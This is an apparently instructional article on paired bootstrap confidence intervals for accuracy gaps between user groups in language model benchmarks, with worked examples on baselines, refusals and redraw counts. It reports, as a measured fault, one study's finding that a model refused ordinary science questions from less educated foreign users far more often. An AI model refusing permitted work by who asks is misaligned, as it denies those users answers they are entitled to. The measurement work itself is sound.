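# Bootstrap confidence intervals for accuracy differences between groups in language model benchmarks

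## What is compared, and why the result is uncertain

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Many evaluators also want to know whether a model gives worse answers to some people than to others, such as users who write in a regional dialect or mention that they left school early. They run the model again under conditions that represent those groups and compare the accuracies. Each accuracy comes from a limited number of questions, so chance alone will produce some of the gaps. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance, and the bootstrap is a way to compute it by repeatedly resampling the observed data.

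### Benchmarks, baselines and groups

The vocabulary varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice guide for outside testers, calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and a single question a "test item". A footnote adds that others often say "benchmark". "Benchmark" and "question" are the plainer words.

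An evaluator compares groups using a baseline and at least one condition. A condition is a version of the prompt or input that represents a group. The baseline is the version the evaluator compares every condition with, often the question alone. The shift is the condition's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points. A negative shift means the group gets less accurate answers. For example, 75% accuracy against a baseline of 80% is a shift of −5 points.

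The most direct way to compare groups in a benchmark is to include a description of the user in the prompt. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed short first-person descriptions before factual questions. One question was which university the German physician Jürgen Aschoff had studied medicine at. The users described included a high school student with a science fair project, a medical historian, and a conspiracy theorist who thinks powerful institutions have doctored academic records. The correct answer is the same for all of them, so any change in accuracy is a fault in the model rather than sensible tailoring. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) had earlier used a similar design, adding a short biography to each of 1,000 science exam questions and using a run with no biography as the baseline.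 The models it tested are now long out of date, but its set-up is still the standard one.

Groups can also be dialects or languages, in which case the evaluator changes the wording of the questions. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote three benchmarks in six dialects, using software that applies documented grammatical rules to standard American English. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". One of the benchmarks was MMLU, a widely used test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) does the same for Vietnamese, with dialect versions that keep the meaning of the original. For languages, the evaluator uses translations.

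Subject categories differ from both because they group questions rather than users. To test whether a model is weaker in chemistry than in history, an evaluator compares its accuracy on two sets of questions without changing anything in the prompt.

### The same questions for every group, or different ones

Whether the groups share the same questions matters more for the statistics than anything about the groups themselves. In a paired design, every group gets the same questions, and the evaluator compares the answers to each question under the condition and under the baseline. In a disjoint design, each group has its own questions. One data set can support both designs. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 960 MMLU questions, each in six languages, with 240 questions in each of four subject groups. Comparing two languages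 on this set is therefore a paired comparison, while comparing the humanities with the sciences is a disjoint one.

Tests that vary the description of the user are nearly always paired, since any description can go in front of any question. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a study of knowledge about the Igbo people of Nigeria, compares each of ten personas with the baseline on the same 888 combinations of question and prompt type, so no group gets an easier test than another. *M-GATE* (2026), which scores how well meaning survives translation into another language and back, is also paired, because every language starts from the same English sentences. But pairing does not reveal the cause of a gap. A lower score for Japanese than for Spanish partly reflects the model's ability and partly the greater distance between Japanese and English, and the benchmark cannot separate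 the two. A related worry is that text rewritten into a dialect by software rules may not match how speakers of the dialect write.

When two groups share no questions, a difference in question difficulty could explain any gap in accuracy between them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, were particularly hard for the 22 models sampled. A model that scores lower in chemistry than in physics on that set may therefore be no worse at chemistry. The same problem arises between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, adds that conclusions change with the choice of task and that many languages may have no benchmark of their own.

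Evaluators accept these drawbacks because translated questions miss what people in a particular place know and care about. *MSQA* (2026) contains 1,064 questions for 11 language groups, all written from local sources, or fewer than 100 per group on average. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares translated benchmarks with exams and quizzes written in the target language. The sets vary widely in size, with 3,600 Norwegian quiz questions, 545 Swedish exam questions and 224 Estonian questions.

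A paired comparison can also unintentionally become a comparison between different sets of questions. The dialect software that Pan and colleagues used leaves a question unchanged when none of the dialect's rules apply, and their main results count only questions that changed. The MMLU accuracy for Chicano English is therefore based on 6,772 questions, and the accuracy for standard American English on 11,672. For GPT-4o-mini, the shift between the two is −6.1 points, but some of that could come from the excluded questions if they were easier. As a check, Pan and colleagues also report accuracies with the unchanged questions included.

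A single analysis can combine the designs. For example, an evaluator may ask whether a user description lowers accuracy more in chemistry than in history. The accuracy change within each subject is a paired comparison, while the comparison between the two changes is disjoint.

### Why a finite set of questions gives a noisy accuracy

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a collection of several thousand, as Akpinar and colleagues did with one of their benchmarks. A second draw would contain different questions, perhaps with a few more hard ones, and the same model would get a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating every benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions that nobody has seen in full. The measured accuracy is then an estimate of the true accuracy, which is the model's accuracy over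 the whole pool.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For questions scored right or wrong it has a short formula:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 800 right answers out of 1,000, p is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. At the same 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 0.3 points for all 14,042 MMLU questions, about 2.6 points for a subject group of 240 questions, and about 4 points for a group of 97, the average group size in *MSQA*.

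Results also vary between runs. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miller shows that this variation adds to the variation from the draw of questions. The formula above already covers both when the model answers each question once. An evaluator who cares only about the questions in the benchmark can leave out the variation from drawing them. NIST calls accuracy on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy over the wider pool "generalized accuracy". The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower, but claims about how a model treats a group of users nearly always concern generalized accuracy.

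The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For 800 correct answers out of 1,000, that is 77.5% to 82.5%. The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated samples. If a hundred teams each drew their own 1,000 questions from the same pool and computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value is the method's coverage.

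The true accuracy is a fixed number that either lies between 77.5% and 82.5% or does not, so it is strictly wrong to say, as people often do, that such an interval has a 95% chance of containing it. With large samples this misreading seldom does much harm. A more serious mistake is to expect the next team's accuracy to fall inside the interval 95% of the time. On average it will do so only about 83% of the time, because the next team's result has noise of its own.

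The interval also accounts only for chance, not for wrong answer keys, bad translations or questions that the model saw in training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. More questions would narrow the interval around the model's accuracy on questions of that kind, but they would not establish that it has "strong reasoning ability".

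A confidence interval for a shift in accuracy is read like one for an accuracy, but the main question is whether it includes zero. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), for example, giving models a profession-specific profile changed accuracy by −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, which is consistent with a modest loss or no loss. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports such an interval for each of four groups of simulated users.

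The short formula works for a plain average and not much more. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the observed sample in place of the unseen pool. The bootstrap redraws from the sample with replacement, so that some observations come up twice and others not at all, recomputes the result each time, and measures how much it varies across redraws. The paper's simplest example uses zeros and ones, the form that right-or-wrong scoring takes, and there the bootstrap agrees with the formula. Diaconis and Efron (1983), in *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, explained that the name comes from the saying about pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps, because one sample produces many. Miller reasonably considers the method unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but it is useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as the gap between the best-served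 and the worst-served of a dozen groups.

### A worked example with twelve user descriptions

In an invented example, an evaluator runs one model through a 1,000-question benchmark thirteen times. The first run uses the bare questions and serves as the baseline, and the model answers 800 of them correctly. Each of the other twelve runs adds a description of a user from a different group before every question.

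| Version of the prompt | Right answers out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Shift from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 | 80.0% | |
| Group A | 776 | 77.6% | −2.4 points |
| Group B | 755 | 75.5% | −4.5 points |
| Group C | 796 | 79.6% | −0.4 points |
| Group D | 788 | 78.8% | −1.2 points |

All four accuracies are below the baseline. A decline is real if the model's accuracy over the whole pool of such questions is lower with the description than without it, and the table alone is not enough to establish that for any of the four.

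The uncertainty in a group's shift from the baseline depends on the noise in both accuracies and on the pairing of the runs. Checking which groups fall outside the baseline's own interval, 77.5% to 82.5%, leaves out the noise in the groups' accuracies, which makes a decline too easy to find, and the pairing, which makes it too hard. Only group B falls outside that interval. All thirteen runs used the same questions, so an unlucky draw of hard ones would have lowered every accuracy and left the shifts much the same. By Miller's formula for paired scores, if two runs have equal spread and their scores correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

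How much the pairing helps depends on how many individual answers changed in each direction, which the table doesn't show. Group A has 24 fewer right answers than the baseline, for an accuracy of 77.6%. If the description turned 24 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, the drop would be very hard to attribute to chance. If it turned 124 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the accuracy would be the same, but the drop would look much more like ordinary variation. There are also eight other descriptions, and with twelve comparisons in total, a convincing gap is more likely to appear by chance. We therefore can't tell from the table alone which of these four groups, if any, the model really serves worse.

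## Setting up the comparison before computing anything

Group B's shift of −4.5 points depends on choices that the table of accuracies doesn't show. The evaluator compared group B with the bare questions rather than with another description, and counted all 1,000 questions, including any the model refused to answer. Other choices could shrink or reverse the shift, and resampling afterwards won't reveal that.

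### These questions, or questions like them

A claim can be about accuracy on only the 1,000 questions in the benchmark, or on the larger population of questions they represent. NIST's February 2026 guidance centres on this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider, by an amount that depends on how consistently the model answers each question.

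*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark run as two layers of chance. Each question i has its own probability p_i that the model answers it correctly, and the draw of questions decides which values of p_i end up in the benchmark. The model then answers each question and is right with probability p_i. With one answer per question, the variance of a single score is the sum of two parts:

p(1 − p) = B + W

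Here p is the average of the p_i, B is the variance of p_i between questions, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures how inconsistent the model is when it answers the same question repeatedly. The standard error is √((B + W)/n) for generalized accuracy and √(W/n) for benchmark accuracy, which has no B term because the set of questions is fixed.

If a model always answers 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly and gets each of the other 500 right 60% of the time, its average accuracy is 80%, W is 0.12 and B is 0.04. The standard error is then about 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.3 for generalized accuracy. If the model instead always gets the same 800 questions right and the other 200 wrong, W is zero, so one run gives the benchmark accuracy exactly, but the standard error for generalized accuracy is still about 1.3 points.

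The balance between B and W varies a lot. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to the next. An evaluator can only separate B from W by running each question several times. Extra runs reduce W but don't change B.

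For a shift, the same split applies to the change in p_i between the baseline and the condition. B measures how much the description's effect varies across questions. If a description lowered the chance of a right answer by the same amount on every question, B would be zero and the two intervals would be equally wide. Real declines can be much less even. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude Opus, a 2024 model, refused to discuss nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and several other topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia. The size of such a decline depends heavily on how many of the benchmark's questions cover those topics.

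The two targets can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same data. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every nonzero benchmark shift is real, including group C's −0.4 points, because a rerun would reproduce it exactly. This is a very weak claim, because the shift might not hold on another thousand questions.

Resampling questions simulates drawing a new benchmark from the pool, so the bootstrap interval is for the generalized shift. The short formula for the standard error also targets the generalized shift, and NIST found that intervals built from it are too wide for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who wants the benchmark shift should keep every question and resample the repeated answers within each one, which requires more than one answer per question. The evaluator in the invented example has one answer per question and wants to generalize, so resampling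 questions is the right method.

### What the group is compared with

The simplest baseline is the bare question, but a shift from it combines the effect of the description's information about the user with the effect of putting any extra text before the question. Using a neutral description of similar length as the baseline removes most of the second effect. A third option is to compare each group with the average over all groups.

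The choice of baseline can change the sign of a shift. Suppose groups A to D were the only groups, and a neutral description lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 79.0%. The average over the four groups is 77.9%, so a group with accuracy between 77.9% and 79.0% would have a positive shift relative to the average and a negative shift relative to the neutral description.

| Group | Shift from bare questions | Shift from neutral description | Shift from average of the four groups |
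|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| B | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| C | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| D | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.9 |

With the bare questions as the baseline, the claim is that group D's description lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. With the neutral description as the baseline, nearly all of that loss comes from adding a description at all. The last column shows only that the model does better for group D than for the typical group in the study. Shifts from the average always add up to zero, so if every description lowered accuracy by five points, this column would show no decline for any group. Adding or removing a group also changes the result for every other group.

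There is some evidence that irrelevant text can affect accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models with personas that included irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and found that accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in some cases. The paper scored each model on the worst of its irrelevant personas, so this is an extreme case, and the personas described the model rather than the user. Still, an evaluator who compared only with the bare question could have wrongly attributed such a drop to whichever group the persona represented.

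Neutral wording is hard to find. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as controls, and their accuracies stayed close to the accuracy with no persona. This suggests that the phrase, which is close to how the models behave by default, is fairly neutral, but not that a paragraph about a supposedly average person would be. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, built its baseline persona from five traits. Two of them leaned towards caution about risk, so the study ran a check without those two. It also used a plainer reference, a sentence stating that no information about the user's preferences was available.

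The best control is often another user description that differs in one trait. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies with matching language and hobbies but different levels of education. On science questions, Claude Opus scored 95.6% with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian user and 69.3% for an Iranian user with little schooling. The last score is 26.3 points below the score with no biography and 25.5 points below the score with the matched biography, so adding a biography explains very little of the drop.

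The evaluator in the invented example keeps the bare questions as the baseline, so the claim is that describing the user lowers accuracy compared with saying nothing about them. Each group has only one description, and a single wording can have quirks that can be detected only by testing several wordings per group.

### Running the baseline against itself

Running the baseline a second time and treating it as a thirteenth group shows how large a shift can be when nothing has changed. If some answers switch between right and wrong across the two runs, and each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the net difference is typically the square root of the number that switch. With 100 switched answers out of 1,000, that is 10 questions, or 1.0 percentage point. With 25, it is 0.5 points, so group C's shift of −0.4 would be within the range expected from a rerun.

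The number of answers that change between identical runs depends on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran the same set-up twice and found that between 0% and 10.9% of a model's answers changed. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero removes most but not all of this noise. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran 150 tool-use tasks ten times at temperature zero on three models. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs was 0.3 to 1.1 points.

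Noise may also differ between the baseline and a condition. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, repeated every model and prompt version three times. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points and varied with both the model and the prompt version. Repeating one or two conditions in addition to the baseline is therefore worthwhile if the budget allows.

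The self-comparison also tests the whole pipeline. If its 95% interval excludes zero, the cause may be chance, which will produce such a result about one time in twenty, or a change the provider made to the model between runs. Two runs can't distinguish a temporary fault at the provider from a noisy model, as the routing study notes about its own data. Running all the conditions over the same period, rather than one after another, at least keeps a fault from affecting only one group.

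Subtracting the result from each group's shift would be a mistake, because random changes in both directions cancel on average and so don't bias a shift in accuracy. Subtraction makes sense for the share of answers that change, which noise always inflates, but even there it can mislead. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often models that grade text change their verdict when the instructions are reworded, and subtracted how often they change it when the instructions are identical. A model that already gives inconsistent verdicts on identical instructions has little agreement left to lose, so it can look stable after the subtraction. The paper does not interpret results for any model whose agreement with itself is below 0.90.

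A self-comparison measures only W, the inconsistency within questions. Even a perfectly consistent model has uncertainty from which questions were sampled, so a self-comparison of exactly zero doesn't make every other shift meaningful.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model sometimes declines to answer, or replies in a form the scoring software can't read. Suppose 100 questions give these results. At baseline the model gets 80 right and 18 wrong, and 2 have no usable answer. With a description of the user it gets 74 right and 16 wrong, and refuses 10. One question is among both the 2 and the 10, so 89 questions have a usable answer in both runs.

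| Treatment of missing answers | Baseline | With description | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 80/100 = 80.0% | 74/100 = 74.0% | −6.0 points |
| Drop them from each run separately | 80/98 = 81.6% | 74/90 = 82.2% | +0.6 points |
| Keep only questions answered in both runs | 73/89 = 82.0% | 73/89 = 82.0% | 0.0 points |

The middle row is the hardest to defend because it compares 98 questions with a different set of 90, so the results are no longer paired. The other two rows are both correct, but they measure different things. Users who mention this background get six fewer right answers per hundred questions, entirely because of refusals. When the model does answer, it is as accurate as when users don't mention the background.

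Counting refusals as wrong is the better default for claims about how well a model serves a group, since a user who gets a refusal gets no answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as wrong, partly to stop a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. Refusal rates can differ widely between groups. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Also reporting the accuracy difference on questions answered in both runs shows how much of a decline is due to refusals.

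A model that gives an unreadable reply may have known the answer and only formatted it badly, so Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from malformed output. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, Mistral 7B gave an unreadable reply on 2,771 of 38,377 documents. Its accuracy was 2.40 points lower under one prompt than under another when those replies counted as errors, and 2.90 points lower when the study dropped every document that any prompt had failed on. No comparison in the study changed sign, but a few replies can matter more on a small benchmark. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable replies. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0% on fewer than 140 questions.

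Timeouts and rate limits are failures outside the model, so the evaluator can resend the question. But resending a question because the model's reply was unreadable gives the model a second chance, which is fair only if every condition gets the same number of chances.

Model providers may apply content filters that block some prompts before the model sees them, and these can remove different questions from different conditions. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested ways of prompting a model to grade other models' answers on 1,753 examples. The filters blocked different examples depending on the prompt, leaving between 1,700 and 1,746 per condition. When Lail and Markham recomputed their main results on the 1,710 examples that got through in all four main rounds of data collection, no accuracy moved by more than 0.2 points and the ranking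 stayed the same. The changes were small partly because the filters had removed at most 3% of the examples, and they might be larger if a condition were missing 10%.

With many groups, keeping only the questions answered in every run can discard many questions. If each of the thirteen runs in the invented example lost a different random 2% of its questions, only about 77% of the questions would have an answer in all of them. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares 18 models with people on reasoning about beliefs, instead limits each comparison to the items that both sides share, which leaves 2,388 items for one model and 2,415 for each of the others. In the example, this would keep about 96% of the questions for each group, but the baseline accuracy would differ slightly from group to group.

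When many answers are missing, it helps to calculate the shift with the gaps filled in as unfavourably and as favourably as possible to the described user. In the 100-question example, these extremes are −8 and +4 points. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) calculates the same kind of extremes for an experiment on whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation sway its next one, where about 7% of the replies were unreadable. The measured effect was −0.17 standard deviations, and the extremes were −0.025 and −0.32. The effect was negative at both extremes, but its size ranged from negligible to nearly twice the estimate.

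### What to record and what to fix in advance

Every choice so far is easy to revisit if the evaluator keeps one row for each combination of question, condition, wording and run. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses a table of this kind, with columns for the question, the model, the score, the subject category and the number of the repeated answer. A study of user groups also needs the condition, the wording and the reason for any missing answer:

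| Question | Condition | Wording | Run | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Baseline | 1 | 1 | answered | 1 |
| 412 | Baseline | 1 | 2 | answered | 1 |
| 412 | Group B | 1 | 1 | refused | 0 |
| 412 | Group B | 2 | 1 | answered | 1 |

The thirteen runs in the invented example produce 13,000 rows, and a second baseline run adds 1,000. Each group's accuracy cannot replace these rows. Chandrahas could not do a paired analysis when reanalyzing a published comparison of nine models, because only the accuracies were public.

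The table should also include the full text of each reply and the exact version of the model that produced it. Temkit's first scoring software recognized "no" more readily than "yes", and rescoring the saved replies with a corrected version changed the estimated effect from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations. An interrupted run had also left 2,186 duplicate rows for one model, and whether that model showed a significant effect depended on which copy Temkit kept. Checking that each combination of question, condition, wording and run appears only once would catch the duplicates before the analysis.

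Easy reanalysis also tempts evaluators to try many comparisons. Three baselines and three treatments of missing answers give nine possible shifts for each group, or 108 for twelve groups, and an evaluator who looks at all of them will probably find a decline somewhere. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down their plan before the first run. Lail and Markham committed the wording of their grading criteria to their code repository before collecting any data, and Chen and colleagues similarly froze their list of tasks.

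In the invented example, the evaluator would write in the plan that the target is the generalized shift from the bare questions, that refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong, and that any question lost to a provider error will be resent. The evaluator would also list the twelve groups, which determines how many comparisons the later correction for false alarms has to cover. The plan would also include the margin, the smallest decline that matters in practice, because an evaluator who had already seen group B's −4.5 points could choose a margin that makes group B pass or fail.

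## Computing the interval for one group

To compute an interval for group A's shift of −2.4 points, the evaluator needs each question's result under both versions of the prompt. With the description, the model got 60 questions wrong that it had answered correctly at baseline, and got 36 right that it had answered wrongly.

| | Right for group A | Wrong for group A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 740 | 60 | 800 |
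| Wrong at baseline | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 776 | 224 | 1,000 |

The 60 lost and 36 gained questions are the discordant questions. The other 904 have the same score in both runs.

### The paired bootstrap step by step

1. For each question, subtract the baseline score from the group's score. The difference is −1 for a lost question, +1 for a gained question and 0 for any other.
2. Average the differences to get the observed shift, which for group A is (36 − 60)/1,000, or −2.4 points.
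3. Draw n questions at random from the n questions in the benchmark, with replacement, and average their differences.
4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times and keep every average.
5. Sort the averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

In pseudo-code:

```
for each question i from 1 to n:
    diff[i] = group_score[i] - baseline_score[i]

for r from 1 to 10000:
    picks = n random whole numbers from 1 to n, repeats allowed
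    redraw[r] = 100 * mean(diff[picks])

lower = 2.5th percentile of redraw
upper = 97.5th percentile of redraw
```

A benchmark of ten questions is small enough to do one redraw by hand:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

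The observed shift is −1/10, or −10 points. Suppose the random numbers are 8, 3, 2, 10, 8, 5, 1, 3, 9 and 4. Questions 3 and 8 appear twice, and questions 6 and 7 don't appear. The differences add up to −3, so this redraw's shift is −30 points. A second draw of 6, 1, 7, 6, 10, 2, 4, 9, 5 and 7 includes the only gained question twice and has a shift of +10 points. Ten questions give an imprecise estimate, so the redraws vary widely. With 1,000 questions, an average redraw leaves out about 368 of them and repeats others, and most of group A's redraws have shifts within about a point of −2.4.

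Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, describes a slightly different form of the procedure, which redraws the questions, computes each system's score on them, and subtracts one score from the other. For accuracy, the two forms give the same result. In the first redraw above, the baseline has 8 right answers out of 10 and the group has 5, which again gives −30 points. Bestgen's form also works for scores that are not averages over questions.

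With several groups, the evaluator should compute every group's shift on the same drawn questions in each redraw. This makes no difference to group A's own interval, but it matters for comparisons between groups. Group B's shift is 2.1 points below group A's, and both shifts use the same baseline run. If the two groups had separate draws, the baseline's noise would enter the comparison twice instead of cancelling out. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) uses the same drawn questions for every model. It also redraws whole tasks, again the same ones for every model, and counts how often each model ranks first. One model ranked first in 52% of redraws and another in 42%. With separate draws, a model could rank first just because it got easier tasks.

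### The standard error from lost and gained questions

For right-or-wrong scores, the paired standard error needs only two counts. Let b be the number of lost questions and c the number gained. The differences add up to c − b. Their squares add up to b + c, because (−1)² and (+1)² are both 1. The variance of the differences is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

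Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the shift:

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The standard error for group A is √(96 − 576/1,000)/1,000, or 0.98 percentage points. The 95% interval is −2.4 ± 1.96 × 0.98, or −4.3 to −0.5 points. The bootstrap endpoints are within about a tenth of a point of these. Group A's result alone is therefore consistent with a decline of between about 0.5 and 4.3 points.

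Without the second term under the root, the standard error is √96/1,000, which still rounds to 0.98 points. The square root of the number of discordant questions, divided by the total number of questions, is therefore a good quick estimate. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, an article on medical statistics, notes that researchers use one variance formula to test whether a difference is zero and another to compute the interval. The formula without the second term is for the test, because it assumes no true difference.

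The formula closely matches a bootstrap on real data. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested ways of prompting models on 1,140 MMLU questions. In one condition, GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its answer in words and a second request matched that text to an option. The model got 60 questions right this way that it had missed when asked directly for the letter, and missed 33 that it had got right, a shift of +2.37 points. The formula gives an interval from +0.72 to +4.02, and Hanna and Feng's paired bootstrap, with 10,000 redraws, gave +0.70 to +4.04. The endpoints differ by 0.02 points, and one question is worth 0.09.

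### When pairing narrows the interval

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would compute a standard error for each accuracy and combine them as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For group A, this gives a standard error of 1.83 points and an interval from −6.0 to +1.2. Because this interval includes zero, the same answers now seem compatible with no decline.

The unpaired interval is wider because it includes variation in the difficulty of the sampled questions as noise in the shift, although that variation affects both accuracies alike. Miller gives the reduction in variance from pairing as twice the covariance, across questions, between the model's probabilities of answering correctly under the two versions, divided by n.

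The saving also shows up in the number of discordant questions. If the answers in the two runs were unrelated, with accuracies of 80.0% and 77.6%, the model would lose about 179 questions and gain about 155, or 334 discordant questions in all. Group A has only 96. Here are four ways to get a shift of −2.4 points:

| Lost | Gained | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.48 | −3.3 to −1.5 |
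| 60 | 36 | 0.98 | −4.3 to −0.5 |
| 124 | 100 | 1.49 | −5.3 to +0.5 |
| 179 | 155 | 1.83 | −6.0 to +1.2 |

The last row has the same interval as the unpaired calculation, so pairing gains nothing when the two runs have no tendency to succeed on the same questions. With more than 334 discordant questions, the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one. That could happen if a description made the model fail on questions it normally answers correctly and succeed on ones it normally misses. This is unlikely with user descriptions, but the wider interval would then be the correct one.

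Another of Hanna and Feng's conditions is close to the last row. GPT-4.1 mini answered without seeing the options, and software then matched its reply to the option with the most similar text. Accuracy fell by 35.2 points, with 454 questions lost and 53 gained. The paired standard error is 1.68 points and the unpaired one 1.87, so pairing narrows the interval by only 10%, compared with almost half in the condition with 33 lost and 60 gained. Pairing probably helps less here because the matching software failed on many questions that the model could answer, so a correct answer to the direct question only weakly predicted a correct answer under the new method.

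Randomness in the model's answers also limits the benefit of pairing. The model in the earlier example is always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Even if a description had no effect on this model, about 240 questions would be discordant, and the standard error would be 1.55 points with pairing and 1.79 without. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions, which is small for this model. Averaging several answers to each question would help more.

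An evaluator can easily lose the pairing by accident. The `bootstrap` function in the Python library SciPy treats two lists of scores as separate samples unless the user sets `paired=True`. Without that setting, passing in the baseline scores and group A's scores gives an interval close to −6.0 to +1.2, with no warning. Passing in a single list of differences avoids the problem.

Some evaluators also choose not to pair questions, not always for a good reason. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how rewording prompts affects models, pairs the questions when it compares accuracy under two versions of a prompt. For other comparisons between wordings, it resamples the two runs independently, on the grounds that the model's replies differ between them. But pairing requires only that both runs use the same questions. If they did, the intervals are probably wider than necessary.

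When only the two accuracies are available, the test has to be unpaired. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test on the nine published models and argued that it was also cautious. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a paired test would have found at least as many real differences. The same reasoning applies to one model under two prompts, where the correlation is usually stronger. An unpaired interval that excludes zero is therefore good evidence of a difference, but one that includes zero may do so only because the per-question results were missing.

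### How many redraws to use

Running the bootstrap twice on the same data gives slightly different endpoints, because the redraws are random. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution of redraws, the typical error in an endpoint of a 95% interval is

endpoint error ≈ 2.7 × standard error / √R

where R is the number of redraws. For group A, an endpoint wobbles by about 0.08 points with 1,000 redraws and 0.03 points with 10,000. Since each question is worth 0.1 points, the endpoints actually move in steps of that size. With 10,000 redraws the lower endpoint is nearly always −4.3 or −4.4, while with 1,000 it usually falls somewhere between −4.5 and −4.2.

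The recommended number of redraws has risen as computers have become faster. Bestgen repeats an older recommendation of 1,000 to 5,000 for a 95% interval, but used 10,000. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, traces the lower figures to a time when computing was expensive, and to the argument that a little extra noise hardly matters next to the noise in the sample itself. Hesterberg replies that two people who analyse the same data should not get noticeably different answers. It takes about 15,000 redraws to be 95% sure that the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the lower endpoint is within 0.25 percentage points of the 2.5% target. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline.

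That is a sensible rule for group comparisons. Group A's upper endpoint is −0.5, and its distance from zero is about six times the random variation from using 1,000 redraws, so even 1,000 redraws would support the same conclusion. If the upper endpoint were −0.05, the evaluator should use 100,000 redraws before deciding whether the interval excludes zero. Running 10,000 redraws of 1,000 questions for twelve groups takes seconds on a laptop.

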